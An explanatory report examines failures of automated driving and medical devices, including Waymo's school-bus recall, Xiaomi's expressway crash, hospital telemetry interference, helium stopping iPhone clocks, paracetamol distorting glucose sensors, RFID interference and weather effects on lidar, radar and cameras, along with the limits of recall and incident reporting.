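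On 29 March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China. The car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance engaged when it reached a lane closed for roadworks. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car, the driver took control a second later, and the car hit the barrier about two to four seconds after the warning. Even with immediate hard braking at 8 m/s², the car would have needed about four seconds and 65 m to stop from 116 km/h.

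In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 Xiaomi SU7s. It said the highway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle extreme situations, and that Xiaomi would fix this with a software update. That description could apply to a failure at almost any stage of the sensor chain. The timeline shows more specifically that the software recognised an obstacle, but too late to give the driver a realistic chance of avoiding it.

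### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Many Waymo vehicles stopped but then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software has features to keep its taxis from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. These features had not made taxis move off while waiting for school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could wrongly determine that a waiting taxi was holding up the bus and move the taxi to make room. Testing only the accuracy of the new prediction method might not have exposed the problem, since the harm came from how the planner used the predictions.

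Waymo found the first known event, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. It identified the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. The Robot Report notes that five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district wanted the taxis off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would comply. Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*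 (2025).

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The November fix could not have prevented this, because the car acted on a person's wrong answer. Remote assistance was supposed to resolve the software's uncertainty, but in this case the car would have done better to stay stopped.

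In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was much longer, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if they had become rarer. Still, the fix did not end the violations. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, attributes this claim to Waymo and says its writers could not check it. The post also points out that a query is not a finding.

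### A hidden police officer and dark traffic lights

The other recall of November 2026 followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the Waymo obeyed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The software probably treated the instruction as cancelled once it could no longer detect the officer. If so, the error resembles the one in Tempe, where the software discarded useful information too soon. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, two weeks before announcing the recall. The update is too recent to tell whether it works when, for example, two officers direct traffic at the same junction or a bus hides one of them for half a minute.

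During San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic lights caused a backlog of requests to its remote staff. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. It suspended its service that evening. Waymo's own account is the main source for these events.

Such a system can fail suddenly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten people each need 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 30 a minute. Delays stay short at 25 requests a minute, but at 45 the backlog grows by 15 every minute. After 20 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes. Each car is behaving as its designers intended, so a test with one car and one dark traffic light would find nothing wrong.

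Waymo said it would give its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks. This should shorten the queue, but the answers also need to be correct, and one given in Austin three weeks later was wrong.

### Hazards detected and mishandled

In most of these cases the sensors had registered the condition that mattered.

| Case | Did the system register the condition? | Failure mode |
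|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian in Tempe | Yes, but under changing labels | No suitable category |
| Tesla, glare, fog and dust | Often not, or too late | Undetected sensor degradation |
| Waymo, flood in April 2026 | Yes | Wrong response |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Not always | Missing category or wrong response |
| Xiaomi, closed expressway lane | Yes, but late | Wrong response, probably through late recognition |
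| Waymo, school buses | Yes | Wrong response, once from remote staff |
| Waymo, hidden police officer | Yes, until the view was blocked | Wrong response |
| Waymo, San Francisco power cut | Yes | Shared dependency |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Tempe also involved a wrong response, because the software delayed braking after it had recognised the danger. One could argue that the sensors failed in the case of the hidden officer, although every sensor's view is sometimes blocked, and a driver who has just seen an officer's signal to wait does not set off just because a van has come between them.

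Better sensors would have helped most in the Tesla crashes. In the other cases, improving what happens after detection would probably have helped more: remembering what the system has already seen, choosing a cautious response when the situation is unclear, and having enough people to answer questions correctly. These cases are not a random sample, because an object that a car's sensors miss may leave no record if no incident follows.

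Several remedies were also narrower than the problem. Measures introduced after the Phoenix closures did not keep cars from driving between cones in the Bay Area, and the June update did not prevent the entries that autumn. The school-bus fix removed one reason the cars drove on but left at least one other. Repairing the mechanism engineers have found is worthwhile, but problems arise when a company assumes the repair covers every closed lane or every school bus and lifts the temporary restrictions as a result.

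Waymo described the November recalls as standard steps in its safety approach, according to The Machine Record, and says its vehicles cause fewer injuries than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Human drivers do not always drive safely around school buses either, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars.

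This defence is partly sound. A company that never filed a recall might be less willing to look for defects, and Waymo's filings contain information that nobody outside the company could have discovered. But a fleet with a good average crash record can still have a serious weakness in one uncommon situation. Unlike one human driver's mistake in passing a school bus, a software error can affect thousands of vehicles on the same day.

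### What recall files and crash reports miss

Recall files are most useful for dates, software versions and the order of decisions. The school-bus report also explains the mechanism unusually well. But the standard form's field for the cause of a defect is blank in Waymo's filings on floods, construction zones and school buses, so any information about causes comes from the description and the chronology.

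Recall forms also suit mechanical parts better than software. In all three recalls, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. That is correct because the vehicles share the same software, but it does not show how often the defect caused trouble. One flood event led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles. To judge the risk, a reader would need to know how many flooded roads or stopped school buses the fleet had encountered. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the December recall, but the recall report gives neither that rate nor Waymo's own.

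The totals are hard to compare because they count different things. Austin documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, while Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's table for the recall query lists eight citations from the Austin district, and the total is withheld as confidential. A single encounter might be counted as a violation on a bus's camera, a police citation and an event in Waymo's logs, or as only one of these.

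Since 2021, the crash-reporting order (Standing General Order 2021-01) has required companies to tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance, whether or not they suspect a defect. Reports can arrive within days. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company informed NHTSA that day and filed the required report five days later. The child had minor injuries. Under the order, NHTSA also received the four reports that started the Tesla investigation.

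Its main limitation is that it applies only to crashes, so it does not cover a taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, even if children were close. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for opening that investigation. The incidents involving the flood, the closed lanes and the power cut could also easily have ended without a reportable crash. Much of the evidence on these problems comes from Waymo's own monitoring, cameras on school buses and people who happened to be filming.

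Reports can also arrive late. The fatal crash in the Tesla investigation took place on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024. Companies can also report only the crashes they know about. Driverless fleets upload data and staff monitor them, but a manufacturer of private cars may receive no signal from a minor collision. A difference in the number of reports from Tesla and Waymo would therefore reflect their data collection as much as their safety.

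## Incident reports from hospitals and patients' devices

Few hospital devices record much about their surroundings, and a single ward contains devices from many makers. Investigators can ask what a driverless taxi detected because the car sends data back to the company that runs it, but evidence of hospital device failures comes mostly from hospital engineers, safety notices, doctors' case reports and a US database of device reports. The three cases with the clearest mechanisms started in parts of the sensor chain that learned models depend on (the radio link, the clock and the measurement itself), not with a model misreading its input.

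### A television signal on the monitors' channel

On Friday 27 February 1998, heart monitors on the thirteenth floor of a building at Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas lost their signals. Patients there wore small transmitters that sent their heart rhythms by radio to a receiver, a method called telemetry. The system used television channel 9, and a local station had begun sending a digital test signal on that channel, according to Putman's *Stiffer Pressure to Move to WMTS Bands*. Health Facilities Management's *Resources regarding Wireless Medical Telemetry Service* identifies the station as WFAA and reports that its tests also disrupted monitors at a second Dallas hospital.

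The television station's signal, strong enough to cover a city, drowned out the signals from patients' transmitters, which run on small batteries. Richard Roa, an engineer then at Baylor, described what staff saw as "just solid Channel 9" (quoted in Long, *FCC Rule Causes Telemetry Quandry for Hospitals*). The interference came and went over the weekend, and the hospital's engineers had to investigate to find the source.

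No component had failed. The system relied on channel 9 staying empty. The channel had been empty for years when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, assigned it to the station. Three weeks after the test, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, reminded hospitals that telemetry was only a "secondary user" of television channels and had to accept interference from licensed broadcasters (FDA, 1998). The FCC knew about the assignment, the broadcaster knew about the test and the hospital knew its own frequency, but apparently nobody had put these facts together. Roa said that engineers asked afterwards why they had not foreseen the interference, and "found out nobody knew it".

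In a joint statement with the FCC, FDA (1998) said that the interference had not significantly affected any patients. It helped that nobody would mistake a screen full of noise for a healthy heartbeat. But a patient whose heart rhythm became dangerous during the outage might have had no working alarm. Baylor spent more than $1 million replacing telemetry within a month, and its hospital group had spent $4.2 million by about the end of 2005.

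The lasting remedy was to reserve radio frequencies for medical telemetry. In *Final Report to the American Hospital Association Taskforce on Medical Telemetry* (Paperman, Pettijohn and colleagues, 1998), a working group of hospital and industry engineers estimated that hospitals needed about 6 MHz of spectrum for 500 transmitters. The group expected this to exceed 12 MHz as large hospitals moved towards 1,000 transmitters. The FCC (2000) then created the Wireless Medical Telemetry Service, which gives telemetry primary status on 14 MHz across three bands.

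FDA's *About Wireless Medical Telemetry* explains that the FCC stopped approving new equipment for the old bands but set no date by which hospitals had to stop using existing equipment. Putman cites a conservative estimate that several hundred hospitals were still using the old frequencies in about 2006. A hospital in Long Beach, California, used to lose signals from 30 or 40 beds when ships came into the harbour, until it switched frequencies in late 2003.

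Regulators can also change the rules for the reserved bands. The FCC later allowed unlicensed devices on one of the channels it had set aside. A reserved frequency also does not protect a device from a strong radio field right beside it, such as that of a tag reader.

### Helium and the timing chip

On 8 October 2018, staff at Morris Hospital near Chicago began reporting that their phones had stopped working. Technicians were installing a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, which uses liquid helium to cool its magnet. Erik Wooldridge, a systems specialist at the hospital, counted about 40 affected devices, all iPhones or Apple Watches. iFixit's *iPhones are allergic to helium* gives his account and a likely explanation.

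Every digital device needs a clock signal to time its processor's operations. Most have traditionally used a vibrating quartz crystal, but Apple had switched to a smaller part containing a silicon resonator. The resonator is a microelectromechanical system (MEMS), a tiny moving structure etched into a chip. It vibrates in a sealed vacuum, with almost no gas to slow it down.

Helium atoms are small enough to pass through materials that keep out air. As they enter the resonator's cavity, the pressure rises and the resonator loses more energy with each vibration. According to *Frequency Stability Degradation in Quartz and MEMS Oscillators*, the resonator's quality factor (a measure of how well it holds its energy) then falls, as does the loop gain of the circuit that drives it, and the oscillation may break down. If the clock stops, the processor stops too.

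Experiments support this explanation. Wooldridge sealed an iPhone 8 Plus in a bag of helium with a stopwatch running on the screen, and it froze after 8 minutes and 20 seconds. iFixit's own iPhone 8 shut down after about four minutes. Both phones were exposed to far more helium than the hospital's phones. However, *MEMs oscillator sensitivity to helium (helium kills iPhones)* (Krasnow, 2018) tested the timing chip separately and found that 2% helium was enough to stop it.

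Parts of the hospital could have reached 2% helium in the air, because the scanner room shared its ventilation with most or all of the building. The whole hospital is unlikely to have reached that level. The installation released about 120 litres of liquid helium over five hours, which would expand to roughly 90 cubic metres of gas. If all of it had stayed indoors and mixed evenly, it could have brought 4,500 cubic metres of air to 2%, about the volume of a 1,500-square-metre floor with three-metre ceilings, but a vent carried an unknown share outside.

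Helium may not explain every phone failure near an MRI scanner. AuntMinnie's *2nd MRI center reports problems with Apple devices* describes a Delaware site with no known leak, where the affected phones never recovered. Many of the Illinois phones recovered over time, as expected if helium gradually escapes from the chip.

Wooldridge found that the hospital's medical equipment kept working, and iFixit's account mentions no harm to patients. But a leak could endanger patients in a hospital that sends ward alarms to nurses' phones, because it could silence the alarms on many phones at once. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* rules out uses like this, in which a failure could lead to death or injury.

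Several sensors contain similar parts. InvenSense, which makes motion-sensing chips, told iFixit that helium can temporarily make its pressure sensors less accurate. The gas can also shift the readings of its gyroscopes, which measure rotation, or temporarily stop the vibration they rely on. Helium should have very little effect on accelerometers.

A drifting gyroscope may be more dangerous than a dead phone because it keeps producing plausible readings. Sierociuk, Macias and Markowski (2025), in *Fractional-Order Identification of Gyroscope MEMS Noise Under Helium Exposure*, put a common motion sensor in a bag of helium. After an hour and a half, its zero reading began to drift about 20 times as fast as before. The random noise hardly changed, so software that looks for a noisy signal would have missed the problem. The drift took about a month in air to return to normal, and the zero reading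 never returned to its original range. They tested only one sensor model, and in a bag of helium, so the result does not indicate how much a leak in a hospital would matter.

How much helium affects a device depends heavily on its packaging. Sierociuk and colleagues cite earlier work in which helium had a negligible effect on a gyroscope in a fully sealed metal or ceramic housing. SiTime, which made the timing chip, says newer versions are immune to helium. Apple's guide, which covers models up to the iPhone 18 Pro, still warns that evaporating helium may impair the phone.

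### From a painkiller to an insulin dose

People with type 1 diabetes can wear a glucose sensor linked to an insulin pump. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin every few minutes, and the pump's software adjusts the insulin. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) can make some of these sensors read too high.

Paracetamol can make a glucose sensor read too high. An enzyme in the sensor reacts with glucose and produces hydrogen peroxide. A voltage at an electrode breaks down the peroxide and releases electrons, and the sensor converts the resulting current into a glucose value. Paracetamol also releases electrons at that voltage. They add to the current, so the reading rises although the patient's glucose has not. The insulin pump may then deliver insulin that the patient does not need, and the patient's glucose can fall low enough to cause confusion, seizures or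 loss of consciousness.

*Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (Matsuyama, Meiri and colleagues, 2025) describes false glucose readings in a seven-year-old boy in a Japanese hospital. The boy wore a Guardian 4 sensor with a MiniMed 780G pump and received intravenous paracetamol after his appendix was removed. An hour after the first dose, the sensor showed 171 mg/dL while a blood test showed 95, a normal value. The readings peaked about half an hour after each dose, and the doctors estimated that these peaks were 55 to 114 mg/dL too high.

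Staff had switched the pump to manual mode for these periods, and the boy came to no harm. From the day after surgery, the pump's target was 120 mg/dL. In automatic mode, a sensor reading of 171 would have led the software to try to lower his glucose by 51, taking his true level from 95 to 44. Doctors usually regard anything below 70 as low. In general, the patient ends up at the target minus the sensor's error, however well the software has learned how strongly that patient responds to insulin.

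Real pumps are more cautious than this because they give insulin in steps, allow for doses that are still working and can stop delivery when the readings fall. But in this case the false readings lasted more than two hours, and a pump cannot take back insulin it has already delivered. The error also tended to be larger when the boy's true glucose was lower, which is when extra insulin is most dangerous. That pattern comes from 12 pairs of measurements in one child, so it needs checking in other patients.

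The effect depends on the sensor. Craig (2024), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Interferring Substances*, a guide for diabetes educators updated in January 2026, compiles the makers' warnings:

| Sensor | Paracetamol | Other substances in the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Guardian 4 | Any dose may raise readings | Hydroxyurea |
| Medtronic Simplera | May raise readings, by an amount that varies between people | Hydroxyurea |
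| Dexcom G6 and G7 | May raise readings above 1 g every six hours | Hydroxyurea |
| Abbott Instinct, FreeStyle Libre 2 Plus and 3 Plus | No warning | More than 1,000 mg of vitamin C a day |
| Eversense E3 and 365 | No warning | Mannitol, sorbitol, tetracycline |

Hydroxyurea is a drug for some cancers and sickle cell disease. Dexcom's *Interfering substances and risks* advises people who take it not to use the G7 for treatment decisions.

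Patients with the same pump can therefore face different risks. According to MiniMed's *Important safety information*, the 780G works with the Guardian 4, the Simplera Sync (a version of the Simplera) or the Instinct, so a nurse who knows only the pump's name can't tell whether paracetamol is a problem.

Manufacturers have reduced the error by redesigning their sensors. According to *Implementation of Continuous Glucose Monitoring in the Hospital*, Dexcom added a membrane to the G6 that keeps interfering molecules away from the electrode, and Abbott attached the enzyme to the electrode in a way that makes its sensor less responsive to them. *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* notes that intravenous paracetamol, which reaches higher levels in the blood than tablets do, might still affect the G6.

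The absence of a warning is also weak evidence of safety. In *Dynamic Interference Testing*, Jensch, Setford and colleagues (2025) exposed two glucose sensors to 68 substances in the laboratory. Paracetamol more than doubled the G6's reading at high concentrations but had no substantial effect on the Libre 2. Ten other substances did affect the Libre 2, and its maker had listed only one of them, vitamin C. Some of the concentrations were far above those found in patients, and several of the researchers work for LifeScan, which sells competing blood glucose meters. Still, they seem right to complain that the rules on interference testing are looser for these sensors than for the meters, although the sensors can control an insulin pump.

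Sleeping on a glucose sensor may compress the tissue around it and cause a falsely low reading, according to Craig. An insulin pump that acts on this reading may suspend insulin and let the patient's glucose rise.

MiniMed tells users to check with a blood glucose meter if their symptoms do not match the sensor reading. This works for an alert adult, but much less well for a sleeping child or a patient who is drowsy after surgery. In hospital, a better safeguard would be a warning when staff prescribe paracetamol to anyone whose sensor is affected by it.

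### Reports on AI-enabled devices

Someone identified the physical cause in the telemetry, helium and glucose cases. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, shows that reports on devices containing AI often stop well short of identifying a physical cause.

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons locate their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In its roughly three years on the market without AI, FDA received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. In 2021, its seller, Acclarent, announced the addition of machine learning. FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons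 the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but Reuters does not give the number of operations. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event.

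Acclarent's description of the AI gives another reason to doubt that it caused the injuries. The company said that the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated a short path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Tracking the instrument appears to be a separate function, which can go wrong without any AI, for example if the system matches the patient's head poorly to the scan. A software update could still have disrupted the tracking, or the AI could have misidentified the anatomy, so that a correctly tracked instrument looked safe when it was not. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury. The reports neither establish nor rule out such a link, but a ninefold rise is a good reason to examine the operations individually.

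Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 of them, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The share of failures that AI caused could be lower or higher. Some of the 115 reports may concern ordinary programming errors. In some of the others, a model may have given a wrong answer, but the person reporting it saw only a device that "did not work".

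According to 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The monitors are implanted under the skin and use AI to reduce false alerts. Medtronic reviewed all 16 reports and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the way data were displayed or to "user confusion", but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the AI failed once or 16 times, or whether a patient's movement or a poor signal contributed.

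### How the US device-report database works

FDA publishes such reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause serious harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, according to FDA's 1998 notice on telemetry. Patients and doctors may also file reports.

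The system is passive, meaning that FDA waits for reports to arrive. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that doctors and manufacturers often fail to report, and that the information they do supply can be unverified and incomplete. Still, FDA has received reports of more than 4.6 million serious injuries since ICIJ published its Implant Files investigation in 2018. With so many reports, the database can reveal an unusual cluster, but it doesn't record how often people used each device without trouble.

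Mandatory reports would have left out much of the evidence in the three cases with known causes. Baylor did not have to report the loss of its monitors if no patient was seriously harmed. The helium incident fell outside the system because phones are not medical devices. The Japanese doctors prevented an injury and described the case in a medical journal. People learned something valuable from all three near misses, the type of event hospitals are least obliged to report.

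Even a careful report may leave out the condition that caused the failure. The person filing it describes the device and the patient, but may not suspect that the cause was a transmitter across town, a gas leak in another room or a drug that a colleague gave for pain. The condition may also disappear before anyone examines the device. If paracetamol distorted a glucose sensor's readings, for example, the manufacturer may find that the returned sensor works perfectly in fluid without the drug.

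### Device reports and vehicle logs

A typical device report resembles the companies' short reports on animal collisions. It contains nothing like the stored data that NTSB used to reconstruct the crash in Tempe.

Some medical devices keep useful logs. Matsuyama and colleagues could use the glucose readings from the boy's pump to time the false peaks to within minutes. But the log alone would have shown only a rise to 171 mg/dL, which is unremarkable in diabetes. The error became visible because staff had also tested the boy's blood.

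A car's stored camera images let an engineer look for a pedestrian the software missed, but a glucose log contains only the sensor's readings, with no other information about the chemistry that produced them. To find the cause of a failure, an investigator needs an independent measurement or a record of what else was happening to the patient. Hospitals usually have such a record, because they log the time of each drug dose, but someone has to think to compare it with the pump's log.

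## Controlled experiments on sensors and models

After a failure in the field, investigators have to work out which of many conditions caused it. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one condition and hold the others as steady as they can, which often lets them identify a cause and the level at which it starts to matter.

### Tag readers beside hospital equipment

Hospitals track equipment with radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, which respond to radio waves from a reader. Many tags have no battery and only reflect the reader's signal, so the reader has to transmit quite strongly, and its waves can disturb nearby medical devices.

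Van der Togt, van Lieshout and colleagues (2008), in *Electromagnetic interference from radio frequency identification inducing potentially hazardous incidents*, tested 41 critical-care devices from 22 manufacturers at a hospital in Amsterdam, with no patients connected. They recorded 34 incidents in 123 tests and classed 22 of them as hazardous. An 868 MHz system for battery-free tags disturbed 26 of the devices, eight of which were also disturbed by a 125 kHz system for battery-powered tags. The median distance between reader and device in these incidents was 30 cm, and the greatest was 6 m.

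Seidman and Guag (2013), in *Adhoc electromagnetic compatibility testing of non-implantable medical devices and radio frequency identification*, describe a larger set of experiments at the FDA. They tested 11 devices with 19 readers and one battery-powered tag, in a room whose walls absorb radio waves. They began with a reader transmitting at full power 1 cm from the device. If the device malfunctioned, they moved the reader away in 5 cm steps until the behaviour changed. They then moved it back 1 cm at a time until the original problem returned, which gave them a threshold distance.

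Interference occurred in 41 of 215 experiments (19%), each of which paired one device with one RFID system. In 20 of the 23 cases involving pumps, it left the pump inoperable. Some defibrillators did not advise a shock for a simulated heart rhythm that needed one, or advised a shock for a normal rhythm. One defibrillator suffered permanent damage, but every other device recovered once the reader was gone. The ventilator was unaffected. The results for the other ten devices were:

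| Device | Year | Experiments with interference | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syringe pump | 1994 | 50% | 40 cm |
| Syringe pump | 2002 | 0% | None |
| Syringe pump | 2004 | 15% | 59 cm |
| Infusion pump | 1995 | 20% | 68 cm |
| Infusion pump | 1996 | 25% | 136 cm |
| Infusion pump | 2002 | 5% | 12 cm |
| Defibrillator | 2002 | 15% | 18 cm |
| Defibrillator | 2004 | 20% | 38 cm |
| Defibrillator | 2008 | 15% | 21 cm |
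| Defibrillator | 2009 | 40% | 51 cm |

These devices had presumably passed their immunity tests. The international standard, IEC 60601-1-2, required life-supporting equipment to withstand a field of 10 volts per metre (V/m) at 915 MHz, the frequency at which interference was most common. The strongest of the 915 MHz readers produced 89 V/m at 2.5 cm, nearly nine times as much.

The standard dealt with stronger fields by recommending a minimum distance from transmitters. For a simple antenna, and not too close to it, the field in V/m is roughly:

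field = 7 × √(power in watts) / distance in metres

A 1-watt reader's field therefore falls to 10 V/m at 70 cm and a 4-watt reader's at 140 cm, the distances the standard recommended for the readers in the experiments. The design was safe assuming nobody brought a reader closer, which is hard to guarantee on a crowded ward. Only the 1996 infusion pump failed beyond its recommended distance, where the field should have been weaker than 10 V/m.

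The standard's 2007 edition also did not require any test of immunity to radiated fields at 13.56 MHz, another common RFID frequency. Seidman, Bekdash and colleagues (2014), in *Feasibility results of an electromagnetic compatibility test protocol to evaluate medical devices*, used a simulator to expose an infusion pump and three patient monitors to such signals. All 48 tests at full strength, 12 amperes per metre (A/m), caused interference. That strength exceeds the limits in two of the three RFID standards they simulated. When they looked for the weakest field that caused interference, one device failed at about 4.3 A/m and the others at 11 to 12 A/m. However, the researchers had shielded the part of each monitor that picks up signals from the body, because it was extremely sensitive, so the monitors would fail in weaker fields in a hospital.

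The limits have since become stricter. The 2014 edition of IEC 60601-1-2 added tests for transmitters close to a device, with fields of up to 28 V/m around 900 MHz. An amendment in 2020 added a magnetic-field test of 7.5 A/m at 13.56 MHz, which one of the four devices in the simulator experiments would have failed. By the formula above, 28 V/m is the field about 25 cm from a 1-watt reader. A device that barely passes could therefore still fail if someone rests a reader on it.

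It is less clear whether newer devices do better. In the 2013 results, pumps from 2002 did better than those from the mid-1990s, but the newest of the four defibrillators did worst. All of these devices predate the stricter limits. *Electromagnetic Interference in the Modern Era* (Prekodravac Filipovic, Milenkovic and colleagues, 2025) still describes medical equipment as increasingly vulnerable because it contains more electronics, but this is a general judgement rather than a test of recent devices.

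Interference appears far less often in incident reports than in the experiments. Seidman and Guag searched the FDA's reports from 1991 to 2013 and found 74 that mentioned RFID. Only two might have involved interference, and neither had enough detail to confirm it. Hospitals may have kept readers far enough away for the problem to be rare. But the interference stops when someone moves the pump or the reader, so the reports would probably miss most such failures. Both groups of researchers recommended that hospitals test their own equipment on site before introducing RFID.

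### Sensors in rain, fog and snow

Researchers can produce the same fog repeatedly in a test chamber, but artificial weather often differs from real weather. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) mentions a chamber where a lidar recorded the water from the sprinklers as vertical pillars. Smith's team instead pointed sensors at fixed targets up to 250 m away in an English field for two years and measured the weather in several places at once. They could not choose the weather, so this was not strictly a controlled experiment, but the targets and sensors were known.

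Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, close to the size of a large raindrop, so heavy rain scatters and absorbs it. During a downpour that peaked at 112 mm an hour, the echo from a target 175 m away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal power, almost hiding the target. Ordinary rain has much less effect. The echo lost an average of about 0.16 decibels for each millimetre of rain an hour, so rain at 5 mm an hour would weaken it by less than one decibel. Fog should have little effect because its droplets are far smaller than the wavelength. The echoes still weakened over one foggy morning, probably because water was collecting on the sensor and the targets.

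Lidar light has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, and even fog droplets scatter it strongly. The light also crosses the fog twice, so if β is the fraction lost per metre over a very short path, the intensity returning from distance r is proportional to e^(−2βr). The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites tests in which lidar returned no points from beyond 20 m when visibility was 50 m.

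In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) used this formula to let a car estimate its own lidar range. Software usually discards the light that fog reflects, but Lee used the reflections from within 3 m of the car to calculate β. In heavy fog on a test track, β was about 0.21 to 0.22 per metre. Lee divided 3.912 by β to get a range of 17 to 19 m. Lee describes that constant as matching a 5% contrast threshold, but it matches 2%. At 5% the range would be about 14 m. The method may still be useful, because a version fitted to the test data predicted, with an average error of 2 m, where the lidar would first detect an object. A car with a lidar range of 18 m that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² would have to stay below about 40 km/h to stop within that distance.

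The same review reports that heavy rain of 45 mm an hour shortens the distance at which lidar recognises objects by about 30%. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, another review, reports that rain of only 2 mm an hour can cut lidar's range from 2 km to 1.2 km, a loss of 40%. Both figures could be right, because signal loss builds up along the path, so light rain matters far more over 2 km than over the 100 or 200 m that a car needs.

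A camera depends on contrast, which fog reduces by scattering light from elsewhere into the line of sight. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compares camera and radar detection by F1 score, which combines the share of real objects a system finds with the share of its detections that are real. A perfect score is 1. The camera scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and its rate of false detections was above 90%. The radar models scored above 0.44 in all conditions.

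Smith and colleagues found that light rain sometimes blurred a camera's image more than an earlier downpour had, because drops had formed on the camera's housing. A forecast or a rain gauge would not detect these drops. Visibility, the usual measure of fog, is also a poor guide to what radar can detect, because it measures the loss of visible light. The rain and visibility limits in a vehicle's operational design domain are therefore only a rough guide to whether its sensors are working. Smith and colleagues conclude that the vehicle must also assess its sensors' performance itself.

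Spray and glare also cause problems, but comparable detection rates for each sensor are scarcer. Tyres throw up clouds of droplets that lidar can register as an object. A low sun can overload a camera's pixels and scatter light inside the lens, hiding dark objects near the sun in the image. It also adds background light from which a lidar must separate its own pulses. More measurements of detection rates would be valuable because glare was among the conditions in Tesla's visibility crashes.

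### Misleading weather comparisons

Weather comparisons can mislead when something else changes with the weather. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors on recordings from Michigan containing 30,104 labelled cars. The detectors did better in heavier snowfall, although Yang and Bos had expected them to do worse. Removing the falling snow from the data raised the scores further, which shows that the flakes themselves made detection worse, but the detectors still did best on the recordings with the heaviest snow.

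The likely explanation is snow lying on the cars. Clean paint acts partly like a mirror and reflects much of the laser light away from the sensor, while snow scatters it in all directions, including back toward the sensor. In heavier snow, each car returned more points, although the cars were not significantly closer. A second dataset, from Canada with a different lidar, showed the same pattern. These results do not show that lidar works better in snow, because the study covered only cars. Pedestrians may well be harder to detect, since they are smaller and don't stand still long enough to collect much snow.

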